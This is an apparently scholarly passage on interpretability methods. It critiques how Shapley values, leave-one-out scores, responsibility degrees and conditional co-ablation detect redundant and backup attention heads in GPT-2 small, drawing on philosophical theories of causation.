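The same paper tests this in a simulation with a dominant model, a clone of it and a specialist. The clone had a high Shapley value but a uniqueness near zero. The specialist had a low Shapley value because it added little to overall performance, but it had the highest uniqueness of the three.

The proposition is correct, but it doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that Shapley values "fundamentally fail to detect redundancy". In the same game, each of the two identical models has a Shapley value of 1/2 and a leave-one-out score of 0, and the gap between them reveals the redundancy. Uniqueness shares a weakness with leave-one-out scores, because both models score zero and an auditor who retired every such model would keep neither. The paper also suggests removing models one at a time and measuring again, which avoids this mistake. Uniqueness also doesn't measure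 quality, so a model can be unique because it makes errors that no other model makes.

The method would be hard to apply to the parts of a single network. Separate models don't react to each other, whereas a dormant backup head writes little while the primary head is in place. Comparing the two heads' outputs in the intact network would make them look different, and the analyst would miss the redundancy.

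Each copy's credit also shrinks as copies are added, so the units that do an essential job can each look unimportant. Adding up their credit helps only if the analyst already knows which units are copies, which is what they were trying to find out.

### Reporting both scores

A natural reply is to report the leave-one-out score next to the Shapley value, and perhaps the solo score as well. A three-unit game shows how this can fail:

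v = a + b − ab + ac

Each letter is 1 if its unit is in place and 0 if it is ablated. Units a and b can each supply the same point, so they are substitutes. Units a and c together supply an extra point that neither supplies alone, so they are complements.

| Unit | Solo | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 2 |

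Unit a adds 1 point to the empty coalition, 0 if only b is present, 2 if only c is present, and 1 if both are. Its overlap with b and its synergy with c cancel, so its three scores match those of a unit that works independently of all others. Adding up the leave-one-out scores doesn't reveal these interactions either, because every column sums to 2, the value of the whole network.

An analyst can still notice that b's scores fall from left to right and c's rise. In a game of three units, the scores are enough to reconstruct the whole game. The difference between a unit's Shapley value and the value given by the midpoint rule determines the dividend of the triple, and three equations then give the dividends of the three pairs.

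With four units, the cancellation can be complete:

v = a + b + c + d − ab + bc − cd + da

Here each unit has one substitute and one complement. Every unit's solo score, Shapley value and leave-one-out score is 1, the same as for four independent units worth 1 point each. But ablating a and b together removes 3 points, while ablating b and c together removes only 1. Pairwise ablations would therefore distinguish this case from four independent units, which the three scores can't do.

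Name movers in GPT-2 small overlap with their backups and also rely on earlier heads to steer their attention. The effects of this overlap and this reliance are unlikely to cancel exactly, but even partial cancellation makes a head look more independent than it is.

Reporting both scores can also fall short when nothing cancels, because the scores can show that a head has a substitute without showing which head it is. Suppose heads A and B can each do one job, and C and D can each do another. All four have a solo score of 1, a Shapley value of 1/2 and a leave-one-out score of 0. These numbers would be the same if A shared its job with C, and B with D. But ablating A and C together is harmless in the first case and loses a whole job in the second.

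### Whether a silent backup deserves credit

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that a dormant backup should get some credit. Suppose a name mover supplies all 10 points of performance on a sentence while its backup writes nothing, but the backup could have fully replaced it. Each head then has a Shapley value of 5 points. This is awkward because the values add up to the intact network's performance, so half of that performance is credited to a head that contributed none of it.

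Philosophers of causation have argued about similar cases for decades. David Lewis's 1973 theory, the best known, starts from the idea that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the theory in detail. A leave-one-out score applies this test to a network and fails in the same cases. Lewis (2004) acknowledged in *Causation as Influence* that "the simplest counterfactual analysis breaks down in cases of redundant causation".

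Philosophers distinguish symmetric overdetermination from preemption. In overdetermination, two processes both run to completion and produce the effect, as when two rocks hit a bottle at the same instant. In preemption, one process produces the effect and prevents the other from doing so. In the standard example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and B doesn't shoot because he sees A fire. In a network, active substitutes are a case of overdetermination, and a dormant backup is a case of preemption.

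According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought overdetermination was a poor test of any theory because people have no clear judgment about it. Splitting credit equally between active substitutes therefore does not contradict any settled intuition. In the preemption case, however, people clearly judge that A killed the dictator and B did not. By that standard, a dormant backup should get no credit for a run in which it was inactive.

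Lewis's treatment of the assassins has a close counterpart in interpretability. The death would have happened even if A had not taken aim, because B would have fired instead. Once A's bullet is in the air, though, B has given up his chance, so the death depends on the bullet, which in turn depends on A. A chain of dependence therefore leads from A to the death, but not from B. In a network, the bullet in flight corresponds to what the name mover has written into the residual stream. Removing that contribution just before the logits, after the backups have run, loses the full 10 points. Unlike the Shapley value, this measure, called the direct effect, distinguishes a primary head from its dormant backup.

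Lewis's later theory (2000) works less well for backups of this kind. Under it, whether one event causes another depends on whether small alterations to the first would alter the second. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Altering her throw slightly changes how the bottle breaks, and altering his doesn't. But in the constructed network from Gong and colleagues, the backup makes up exactly what the primary units lose, so altering the primary units doesn't change the output. Self-repair in real models is usually incomplete, though, and small changes to a name mover do reach the output.

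The best defense of crediting the backup is that the Shapley value averages over networks with different parts missing, and a backup is valuable to a network that might lose some of its parts. That is a good reason to compute the value, but not to interpret it as a share of the work that the intact network did. A backup that contributes nothing to the intact network is also an idealization, since the backups in GPT-2 small contribute a little even with the name movers in place.

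### What single interventions miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies the distinction between overdetermination and preemption to interpretability. Researchers mostly look for causes by intervening on one component at a time, but when several components are each sufficient for an effect, no single intervention removes it. Redundancy is common in trained networks, which often lose little performance when pruned. Mueller concludes that current methods miss an unknown number of components.

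Mueller gives the example of two neurons that each push a third close to its maximum, so ablating either one alone has little effect. One of the two might respond to geography and the other to politics, though both might lead the network to predict the name of a country. They would look like substitutes on a narrow set of questions but not on a broader one, so equal Shapley values on one task don't show that two components are interchangeable in general.

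Mueller argues that missing a few components can matter even in a very large search space, because the losses may not be random. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will systematically hide those kinds. Mueller also argues that single ablations can miss redundant components even though effects in a network are graded. Overlapping components may show only very small partial effects, and researchers usually apply a cut-off, which turns graded effects back into a list of causes and non-causes.

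The proposed remedy is to ablate active components, inject activity into inactive ones, and keep any component for which either test has an effect. This roughly means keeping every unit with a nonzero leave-one-out or solo score. It works both when any one unit is enough and when the network needs all of them. But it finds no heads in the network that needs any three of its ten, because both scores are zero for every head. The Shapley value has a clear advantage there.

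Mueller also says that single ablations would find a preempting component but not its backup, which is true only if the backup is weaker. If the preempting component is worth 10 points alone and the backup 8, their leave-one-out scores are 2 and 0, but if both are worth 10, both scores are 0.

Mueller acknowledges that the evidence is the weakest point in the argument. As of 2024, researchers had found preemption in large language models but had not demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination. When components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each remains detectable. Ye's sorting models may be an example of simultaneous overdetermination, since ablating their Gradient Bloats together did about four times the damage of ablating them singly. But those were small transformers, and we can't tell from the joint damage alone whether all the components were active or some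 were dormant.

### Degrees of responsibility

In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that keeps Lewis's idea of dependence. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it under some contingency, a hypothetical change to other events. Each of two simultaneous throws is a cause, because the bottle's breaking would depend on either throw if the other didn't happen. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, builds on this definition.

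A further condition excludes preempted causes. In the contingency, the event must still produce the outcome when any of the steps between them are set to their actual values. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Whether the bottle breaks depends on Billy's throw only in the contingency where Suzy doesn't throw. But Billy's rock actually missed, and if it is set to miss in that contingency too, the bottle stays whole, so his throw fails the condition.

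Whether Suzy and Billy both count as causes depends on which variables the model includes. If it includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, the two are interchangeable, so both count. The value function v is this kind of model, because it includes only which units are in place and how well the network performs. To exclude a dormant backup, a model must also include what each unit wrote.

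Chockler and Halpern then turn causation into a matter of degree. If k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on an event, the event's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

The degree of responsibility is zero for an event that is not a cause. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

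Applied to networks whose substitutes are all active, the measure separates cases that the Shapley value treats alike:

| Unit | Shapley value | Leave-one-out | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of n units is enough | 1/n | 0 | 1/n |
| The network needs all n units | 1/n | 1 | 1 |
| Any three of ten heads are enough | 1/10 | 0 | 1/8 |
| U, which needs one of ten copies | 0.909 | 1 | 1 |
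| Each of the ten copies | 0.009 | 0 | 1/10 |

The copies' degree of responsibility falls as 1/k with k copies, much more slowly than their Shapley value of 1/(k(k + 1)). The degree also measures fault tolerance. Chockler and Halpern note that a system that needs only one of three states, each with a degree of 1/3, can survive two simultaneous failures. In a network with unequal units, the highest degree determines how many failures the network can survive. If any unit has a degree of 1, its failure alone is enough to lose the outcome.

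Engineers who verify hardware and software had also run into the weakness of one-at-a-time tests. Mutation coverage counts an element of a system as covered if changing it alone makes the system violate its specification. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) describes a set of requests that all count as uncovered because the specification still holds after a change to any one of them, though each plays a role in satisfying it. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman introduced responsibility to measure how relevant each component is in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*.

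In the preemption case, Billy's degree of responsibility is 0, but Suzy's depends on which contingencies are allowed. If we allow the contingency in which Billy's rock misses, as it actually did, the bottle's breaking depends on Suzy's throw with no other change, and her degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest that this contingency may be unreasonable because Billy's aim was perfect. If it is excluded, her degree is 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) likewise makes her degree depend on how the contingencies are ranked.

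Freezing a backup at the output it had in the actual run seems strange for rock throwers, but it is a routine experiment on a network. Gong and colleagues did something similar when they ablated the name movers and froze the heads their method had selected at the outputs those heads had in the intact network. If a primary unit has one perfect dormant backup, its degree is 1 when freezing is allowed and 1/2 when the backup can respond. Freezing suits questions about the run that took place, while letting the backup respond suits questions about what the network can withstand.

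Responsibility also has drawbacks. It needs a yes-or-no outcome, so an analyst must choose a cut-off for a graded measure such as the logit difference, and a unit's degree of responsibility can jump when the cut-off moves. It depends on how many units must change, so it doesn't measure how much each contributes. Deciding whether something is a cause is NP-complete even when every variable has only two values, so no known method is fast for all large systems.

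The underlying theory is also disputed. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the strategy counterfactual accounts of causation use to handle overdetermination and preemption gives wrong answers in other cases, including one of double prevention, where one event prevents another that would have prevented the effect. Double prevention can also occur in networks, for example when one head weakens a negative name mover.

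### Which score answers which question

Consider again a primary unit P that supplies 10 points and a dormant backup B that could replace it completely. The measurements disagree about these two units because they answer different questions:

| Question | Measurement | P | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the work in this run? | Direct effect in the intact network | 10 | 0 |
| What can be deleted alone? | Leave-one-out score | 0 | 0 |
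| What can be deleted together? | Joint damage from ablating the set | 10 for the pair | 10 for the pair |
| What would take over if P failed? | Rise in leave-one-out score after ablating P | – | 10 |
| What is a unit worth if any of the others may be missing? | Shapley value | 5 | 5 |

Direct effects measure a unit's work only when the unit writes to the output itself. Head 5.5 in GPT-2 small contributes by passing information to later heads, so a researcher has to trace its influence through them. Mueller recommends keeping such intermediate components in an explanation even when they have little effect on the output. In the small model Pythia-70M, researchers traced the inputs to the unit that continues number lists and found earlier units that detect single numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. A search based only on effects on the output had missed this chain.

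A component with a leave-one-out score of zero can be deleted without changing measured performance, but the other scores are then out of date because they were computed with that component present. *MinShap* makes a similar distinction for input variables, between how much a variable contributes and whether the others make it unnecessary.

No list of single-unit scores can determine which units are safe to delete together, as the ring of four units showed. The direct test is to ablate the proposed units together. This is practical for pairs, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, but larger sets soon become too numerous to test them all.

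Identifying which heads would take over after a failure requires measurements before and after it, because scores from the damaged network alone can't distinguish heads that have become important from heads that already were. Gong and colleagues tested rankings of heads with the name movers already ablated. The best ranking that used only the damaged network had a 0.77 probability of placing a documented backup above another head. Comparing each head's effect in the intact and damaged networks raised this to 0.94.

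The answer also depends on which units fail. Gong and colleagues selected, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best matched the name movers on three measures: the damage they caused, the change in the model's output and their depth in the network. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the probability averaged 0.40, which is below chance. The Shapley value averages over all such failures, so it can't identify the heads that would replace one particular set.

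## Scores that report redundancy separately

Each unit in a network of n units has 2^(n−1) marginal contributions, one for every coalition it can join, and the Shapley value reports only their weighted mean. Other scores report the smallest or largest of these contributions, or how they change when another unit is missing.

Some of these alternatives can't separate substitutes from complements any better than the mean does. Every game has a dual, in which a coalition is worth what the network loses when that coalition is ablated:

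v*(S) = v(N) − v(N without S)

If any one of n units is enough, ablating a coalition costs nothing until it contains all n. The dual is therefore the game in which the network needs all n units. A unit's gain from joining coalition C in the dual equals its gain in the original game from joining all the units that are neither itself nor in C. Each unit thus has the same list of gains in both games, but a gain that occurs in a small coalition in one game occurs in a large coalition in the other. A score that treats small and large coalitions alike must give the same result for both games. The mean, the minimum and the maximum all do this:

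| Summary of a unit's gains | Any one of n units is enough | The network needs all n | Any three of ten are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (Shapley value) | 1/n | 1/n | 1/10 |
| Smallest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In the smallest coalition (solo) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In the largest coalition (leave-one-out) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A score can separate the first two games only if it distinguishes small coalitions from large ones or measures more than one unit at a time.

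### Scores for pairs

Take two units i and j and a coalition T that contains neither. Their interaction in T is

Δ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

This is the change in i's gain when j is also present. It is negative where the two units overlap and positive where they help each other. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed in 1999, averages Δ(T) over all such coalitions and gives every coalition size equal weight:

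I(i, j) = the sum, over all T without i and j, of (t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!) × Δ(T)

where t is the number of units in T. In terms of dividends, I(i, j) is the sum of d(T)/(|T| − 1) over every set T that contains both units.

The Shapley interaction index for each pair is −1/(n − 1) when any one of n units is enough and +1/(n − 1) when the network needs all n, so its sign distinguishes the two cases. The sign of a single dividend is less reliable. Three perfect substitutes have a triple dividend of +1, which looks like cooperation, but the index for each pair is −1 + 1/2 = −1/2.

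The index can still miss redundancy because it averages over different sets of other heads. When any three of ten heads are enough, two of them help each other if exactly one other head is present, since together they complete the trio. They overlap if exactly two others are present, since either one would complete it. These effects cancel, so the index is zero, as it would be for ten independent heads.

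Qu and colleagues computed dividends for groups of attention heads in each layer and used them to modify the network. They left the group with the largest positive dividend in each layer unchanged. In the other heads, they cut the weights of tokens with an average attention weight above 0.1 to a tenth and spread the difference over the remaining tokens. Average accuracy on eight text-classification datasets rose by 5.5 to 10.5 points in the four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, more than a third of the gain came from one dataset, where accuracy rose from 11.6% to 43.8%.

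These gains don't show whether a negative dividend means competition, as the researchers believe, or redundancy. If the other heads had only duplicated the protected coalition, changing them should have made little difference, so some of them were probably hurting performance. But a flatter attention pattern may improve a head regardless of how it interacts with others. An earlier method that adjusts heads one by one, without dividends, raised Llama's average by 1.8 points.

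Their games also cover one layer at a time, with every other layer intact. GPT-2 small's name movers are in layers 9 and 10, and most of their backups are in layers 10 and 11. A game limited to layer 9 would not ablate the backups in later layers, so its dividends could not measure the overlap between them and the name movers.

### Where pair scores fail: three-way XOR

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* uses three-way XOR to prove that pair scores can mislead. This function outputs 1 if an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing two of the inputs gives no information about the output.

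In the theorem, the players are the inputs, and a coin flip replaces each missing input. The value of a coalition is the model's average output, which is 1/2 unless all three inputs are present. The only interaction is therefore the triple's dividend, which is +1/2 when the correct output is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair half of this, +1/4 or −1/4. An analyst who reads a negative sign as redundancy would conclude that the inputs are substitutes in half of the examples, although the output depends on all three in every example. According to the theorem, a second family of scores, which includes the Shapley–Taylor index, gives every pair zero.

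Both failures depend on choices the analyst makes. The sign changes because the value function is the model's output instead of its performance. If performance is measured by squared error, a coalition is worth 1/2 when it contains all three inputs and 0 otherwise, and the index is +1/4 for every pair on every example. The Shapley–Taylor index gives pairs zero only if the analyst also computes it for triples, and then the triple's score contains the missing 1/2. If the analyst scores only individual inputs and pairs, those scores must sum to the whole value, so each of the three pairs receives a third of the triple's dividend.

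A pair score still cannot show whether a third unit is necessary. Suppose each pair of three units adds 1/4 and the triple adds nothing further. Every pair then has an index of +1/4, as in the XOR game measured by squared error, but here any two units are useful without the third. The paper describes the theorem as an exact failure on this function, not as a universal impossibility.

The researchers also trained small networks on XOR and report that their own scores recover up to 411 times as much signal as pair scores. This ratio grows without limit as the pair score in its denominator approaches zero. The paper also gives a ratio of 411 for the Shapley interaction index, but its theorem implies a ratio of 2 (1/2 divided by 1/4). Positive and negative pair scores probably cancelled when the researchers averaged over inputs.

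### Uniqueness, redundancy and synergy

The same paper proposes replacing the single signed number with three numbers for each unit:

uniqueness = the unit's smallest gain in any coalition

redundancy = its solo score − its smallest gain

synergy = its largest gain − its solo score

The three scores add up to the largest gain. A unit scores (0, 1, 0) when any one of n units is enough, and (0, 0, 1) when the network needs all n. An independent unit worth 1 scores (1, 0, 0).

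Uniqueness, redundancy and synergy show overlap and dependence that cancel in other scores. In the game v = a + b − ab + ac, unit a has a solo score, a Shapley value and a leave-one-out score of 1, like an independent unit. Its gains are 1, 0, 2 and 1, so its uniqueness is 0, its redundancy 1 and its synergy 1. Each unit in the four-unit ring has one substitute and one complement, and gets the same three numbers. These numbers don't identify a unit's partners, so the paper adds two scores for each pair, the largest positive and the largest negative value of Δ(T), reported separately so that they can't cancel.

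The definition can miss spare heads because it measures redundancy only as a fall from the solo score. When any three of ten heads are enough, each head's solo score is zero, so there is no fall to measure. Each head gets (0, 0, 1), the same as if the network needed all ten, although seven are spare. Subtracting the leave-one-out score from the largest gain would give 1 when seven heads are spare and 0 when all ten are needed.

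The researchers tested the method on ten heads of GPT-2 small, using mean ablation on the Mary-and-John task. They ran all 1,024 coalitions on 30 sentences and repeated this for five samples of sentences, which took 21 minutes on one processor. The table shows seven of the heads, in points of logit difference:

| Head | Role | Solo | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
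| 9.6 | name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| 8.6 | steers attention away from "John" | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 5.5 | detects the repeated name | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.14 |
| 3.0 | detects the repeated name | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 4.11 | marks each token with the one before it | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

Heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 have solo scores at or below zero but substantial synergy. The paper presents them as heads that activation patching misses, which is true if patching means the solo score, but not if it means denoising or noising, the two common forms. In measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, heads 9.9 and 10.0 ranked first and third of all 144 heads under denoising, and 4.11 ranked seventh under noising. Head 9.9's denoising score was high (2.58), probably because denoising restores an output that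 the steering heads helped to shape.

The pair scores fit what researchers already knew about the circuit. Heads 3.0 and 5.5, which both detect that "John" occurs twice, are the most redundant pair (redundancy 0.226, synergy 0). Synergy is strongest between head 5.5 and the four steering heads, which use the information it supplies. Those pairs average 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy.

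Among the ten heads, pairs with the same role show more synergy than redundancy, although the paper also claims that such pairs are mostly redundant. Pairs of name movers average 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, and pairs of steering heads average 0.200 and 0.039. The heads outside the game may have hidden some redundancy. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 26 players, the solo score of head 8.6 fell from 0.47 to 0.02. It would have stayed the same if they had ablated every outside head in both games, so they apparently left outside heads in place. In the ten-head game, the backups could therefore compensate for a missing name mover in every coalition.

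The redundancy score does not detect the backups in the 26-head game, which is a better test because it includes several of them. The six heads that the paper labels as backups have redundancy scores between 0.02 and 0.19, among the lowest in the table. Two of them, 11.3 and 11.6, are not among the eight backups that Wang and colleagues documented. The highest scores belong to the negative name movers, 10.7 (3.07) and 11.10 (2.70).

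Head 10.7 has a solo score of 1.05 but lowers the logit difference by 2.02 in its worst coalition, so its redundancy score mostly measures opposition. A backup restored alone has little information about which name to copy. All six labeled backups have solo scores below zero, so they have no positive solo contribution for the restored name movers to reduce. The pair scores also mix opposition with redundancy. Pairs of a negative name mover and a steering head have an average synergy minus redundancy of −0.88, although neither head can replace the other.

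With 26 heads there are about 67 million coalitions, so the researchers are unlikely to have tested them all. A sample can miss the coalitions where a head's gain is smallest or largest. A backup's gain should be largest when the name movers and the other backups are missing but the heads that detect the repetition and steer attention are present. Random sampling rarely produces this combination.

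### The smallest and the largest contribution

*MinShap* replaces the mean in the Shapley value with the minimum. It counts an input variable as redundant if its leave-one-out score is zero, meaning that the other variables already contain its information. The method relies on null monotonicity: if a unit adds nothing to a coalition, it also adds nothing after more units join that coalition.

Under this condition, and if gains are never negative, a unit's smallest gain is zero exactly when its leave-one-out score is zero. If the unit adds nothing to some coalition, it adds nothing to the largest one, which contains all the others, so its leave-one-out score is zero. Conversely, the leave-one-out score is one of the gains, so if it is zero, the smallest gain is zero.

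With exact measurements, then, the minimum selects the same units as leave-one-out. But it is less sensitive to noise, because a variable must appear useful in every sampled order to be selected. In simulations with 20 variables and 3,000 observations, the sets selected in 100 repetitions were compared using a similarity index that is 1 when two sets are identical. For a model made mostly of linear terms, the average was 0.98 for the minimum and 0.71 for leave-one-out. For a nonlinear model, the averages were 0.78 and 0.74. Repeating leave-one-out on many subsamples closed most of the gap but took much longer to compute.

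Null monotonicity holds when any one of n units is enough, because once one is present, the others add nothing, no matter how many more units join. The property fails when the network needs all n. With two such units, each adds 0 to the empty coalition and 1 to the other unit. The smallest gain is 0, so the method would call both redundant, although removing either one destroys the network's performance. It would also select none of the essential units if there were more than two.

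The inputs of three-way XOR fail in the same way, because each adds nothing until the other two are known. For statistical variables, the paper excludes such cases by assuming faithfulness, which requires every connection in the causal graph to appear as a dependence in the data. XOR violates this assumption because each input helps cause the output but is statistically independent of it.

The paper extends the method to attention heads and circuits, but acknowledges that null monotonicity may fail there because of strong redundancy, nonlinear interactions or changes in the network after ablation. The difficulty is dependence between units, which is common in circuits, rather than perfect substitutes, which satisfy the condition. For example, if a unit U works only when at least one of ten copies of another unit is present, U adds nothing to the empty coalition, so its smallest gain is zero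 even though the network can't work without it.

According to the paper, the condition is most plausible for the features of sparse autoencoders, which decompose a network's activations into parts that combine almost additively. But in an exactly additive game, a unit's smallest, average and largest gains are equal, so the choice between them matters least for these features.

Each uniqueness score in the ten-head game is a head's smallest gain, so these scores show how using the minimum would affect real heads. All three name movers and head 4.11 have negative values, while the other six heads have values between 0.14 and 0.37. Keeping only heads with a positive minimum would therefore remove every name mover and keep the heads that steer them.

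*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* scores a unit by the largest gain it adds to any coalition, rather than by its average gain. Any unit that helps at least one coalition therefore scores above zero. The score can't show whether a unit has a substitute, because a unit scores 1 both when any one of n units is enough and when the network needs all n. In the 26-head game, the largest gain ranks the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 seventh and ninth, above name mover 10.0, because each of them raises the logit difference in at least one coalition.

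Both extremes are also more sensitive to measurement error than the mean. In a ten-head game, each head has 512 gains. With independent errors of standard deviation 0.1 in the measured gains, a head that does nothing would have a largest gain of about 0.3 and a smallest of about −0.3, while its average would be close to zero. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* derives how many samples are enough to limit such errors. For a performance measure between 0 and 1, about 2,100 samples per coalition would be enough to estimate all 1,024 values to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A redundancy or synergy score could still be wrong by 0.2, because the errors of several coalitions add up. The GPT-2 experiment used 30 sentences per coalition in each sample, and its measure, the logit difference, has no fixed range.

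### Growth after a removal

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to answer a narrower question, which is what takes over when a particular set of units fails. The analyst names this primary set. The method measures the effect of ablating another unit u, first in the intact network and then with the primary set already ablated, and takes the difference:

growth of u = size of u's effect with the primary set ablated − size of u's effect in the intact network

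The effect is the change in the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary, so the method can be used without knowing the right answer. The size of the effect is the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by the probability that the intact network gives it. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so it counts as no effect.

Let total performance be 1, with size measured by the loss of performance. If the network needs all n units, growth is −1 for each, because ablating u changes nothing once any other unit is gone. If any one of the n units is enough, growth is +1 when the primary set contains all the other substitutes and 0 when it leaves out even one, because the one left out can still replace u. The method therefore detects several perfect backups only if the primary set includes all but one of them. It works in GPT-2 small because the eight backups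 are imperfect substitutes, so each still matters a little when the others are present.

Growth captures interactions that pairwise tests miss. Suppose any one of a, b and u is enough to prevent damage. Ablating one or two of them then causes no damage, so every pair has an interaction of zero, but ablating u after a and b causes the full damage of 1.

The general rule follows from dividing damage among sets of units, as dividends divide performance. The damage from ablating a set is the sum of the interactions of all its subsets. Subtract the damage from ablating the primary set alone from the damage of ablating it together with u. The subsets without u appear in both sums and cancel, which leaves

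effect of u with the primary set ablated = effect of u alone + the sum of u's interactions with every non-empty subset of the primary set

Subtracting u's effect in the intact network leaves only the interactions. Three primary units give seven interactions, and two ablations per candidate measure their total. Growth doesn't exactly equal this total because the method compares the sizes of the two effects instead of subtracting one effect from the other. Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel in the total, as they can in a Shapley value.

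In GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary set, the method needs 283 runs through the test sentences to score the other 141 heads. The probability that it ranked a documented backup above another head was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best gradient-based score from the intact network. Ranking heads by the size of their effect after the ablation, without the subtraction, reached 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Measuring only interactions with single name movers took 567 runs and reached 0.927, so interactions among larger sets added little here.

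Several controls support the result. The probability stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 when the researchers replaced zero ablation with three other kinds of ablation. It rose to 0.983 when they held the layer-normalization factors at their original values, so rescaling did not create the signal. Applying the same subtraction to a gradient-based score gave 0.938. When they used the matched random sets instead of the name movers, the probability was only 0.40.

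However, the documented backups are a favorable test. Wang and colleagues identified them by their direct influence on the logits after ablating the name movers, and a score that measures the change in that same influence reaches 0.971. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the similarity between the method and the experiment that produced the labels. Backups also take only four of the first eight places in the ranking and six of the first 20.

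Gong and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads complete the circuit. They ablated the name movers in the whole network and in the circuit, and compared how much the logit difference fell in each. The gap between the two falls was 0.47 for a circuit without backups. Adding the eight heads with the highest growth lowered it to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.50 for random additions. Choosing heads by the size of their effect after the ablation lowered it further, to 0.18, but that ranking finds fewer documented backups, so a small gap doesn't show that a method has found the right heads.

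The researchers then ablated the selected heads together with the name movers and compared the result with that of ablating the documented backups and the name movers. The two logit differences were 0.99 points apart, modestly closer than the 1.24 points for random sets of eight heads. Heads chosen by effect size alone did worse than random, at 1.71 points.

The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In 12 further tests on four kinds of mechanism in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues compared each head's growth with the performance lost when they froze that head after ablating the primary set. The rank correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.20. In eight other models, the method was used to add heads to a circuit that continues repeated sequences. These heads outperformed random additions in all eight models but outperformed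 the next most typical heads of the same kind in only five, so choosing more heads of a known type worked almost as well.

Conditional co-ablation also requires the analyst to know the primary set already. Testing every possible set of three primary heads in GPT-2 small would mean ablating about 17 million sets of four heads. The method is therefore more useful for finding the backups of a known circuit than for discovering redundancy in an unexplored network.

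### Substitutes as one player

Treating known substitutes as a single player stops the Shapley value from splitting their credit. In terms of dividends, the value of a group G is

φ(G) = the sum of d(T) / (1 + the number of units in T outside G), over every T that contains a member of G

The value of a group treated as one player generally differs from the sum of its members' separate values. In the earlier example of a main unit with two identical backups, grouping the backups lowers their combined value from 5.33 to 4. When a unit U needs any one of ten copies, grouping the copies raises their combined value from 0.09 to 0.5. Grouping can therefore lower or raise the credit given to redundant units. It also changes the credit of units outside the group. In the second example, U's value falls from 0.91 to 0.5.

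The choice of group assumes that its members do the same job. Suppose A and B can each do one job worth 1, and C and D can each do another. The correct groups are {A, B} and {C, D}, but an analyst might wrongly pair A with C and B with D:

| Grouping | Solo, each group | Shapley value, each group | Leave-one-out, each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} and {C, D} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, C} and {B, D} | 2 | 1 | 0 |

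The Shapley values are the same for both groupings, so they can't show which is correct. The leave-one-out scores can, because they equal the Shapley values for the correct groups and are zero for the wrong ones. But equal scores don't prove that a grouping is correct, because the scores are also equal when all four units are in one group, and they might be equal for a group whose overlap with outside units cancels out its dependence on them.

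Researchers can group components by architecture, role or measured interaction. Qu and colleagues grouped the heads in each layer that share keys and values, the parts of attention that determine what information a head can find and pass on. This keeps the number of coalitions small, but heads that share keys and values can still have different queries, so they need not be substitutes. Overlap within a group is included in that group's value, so only overlap between groups can appear as a negative dividend.

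Grouping by role fits the question better, but it depends on how well the roles are understood. The eight documented backups in GPT-2 small don't all behave like name movers, and some copy both names. A group of name movers and backups would get a single value despite these differences. If the group also contained a head such as 10.7, which attends to names in the same way but suppresses them, its value would combine helpful and harmful effects.

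Researchers can use measured interactions to find smaller groups, such as heads 3.0 and 5.5, which both detect the repeated name. Such a group depends on the task and the ablation used to measure the interactions. Its score can't show how many members could fail before performance drops, because the members are always present or absent together. Measuring that requires ablating them separately and in combinations.
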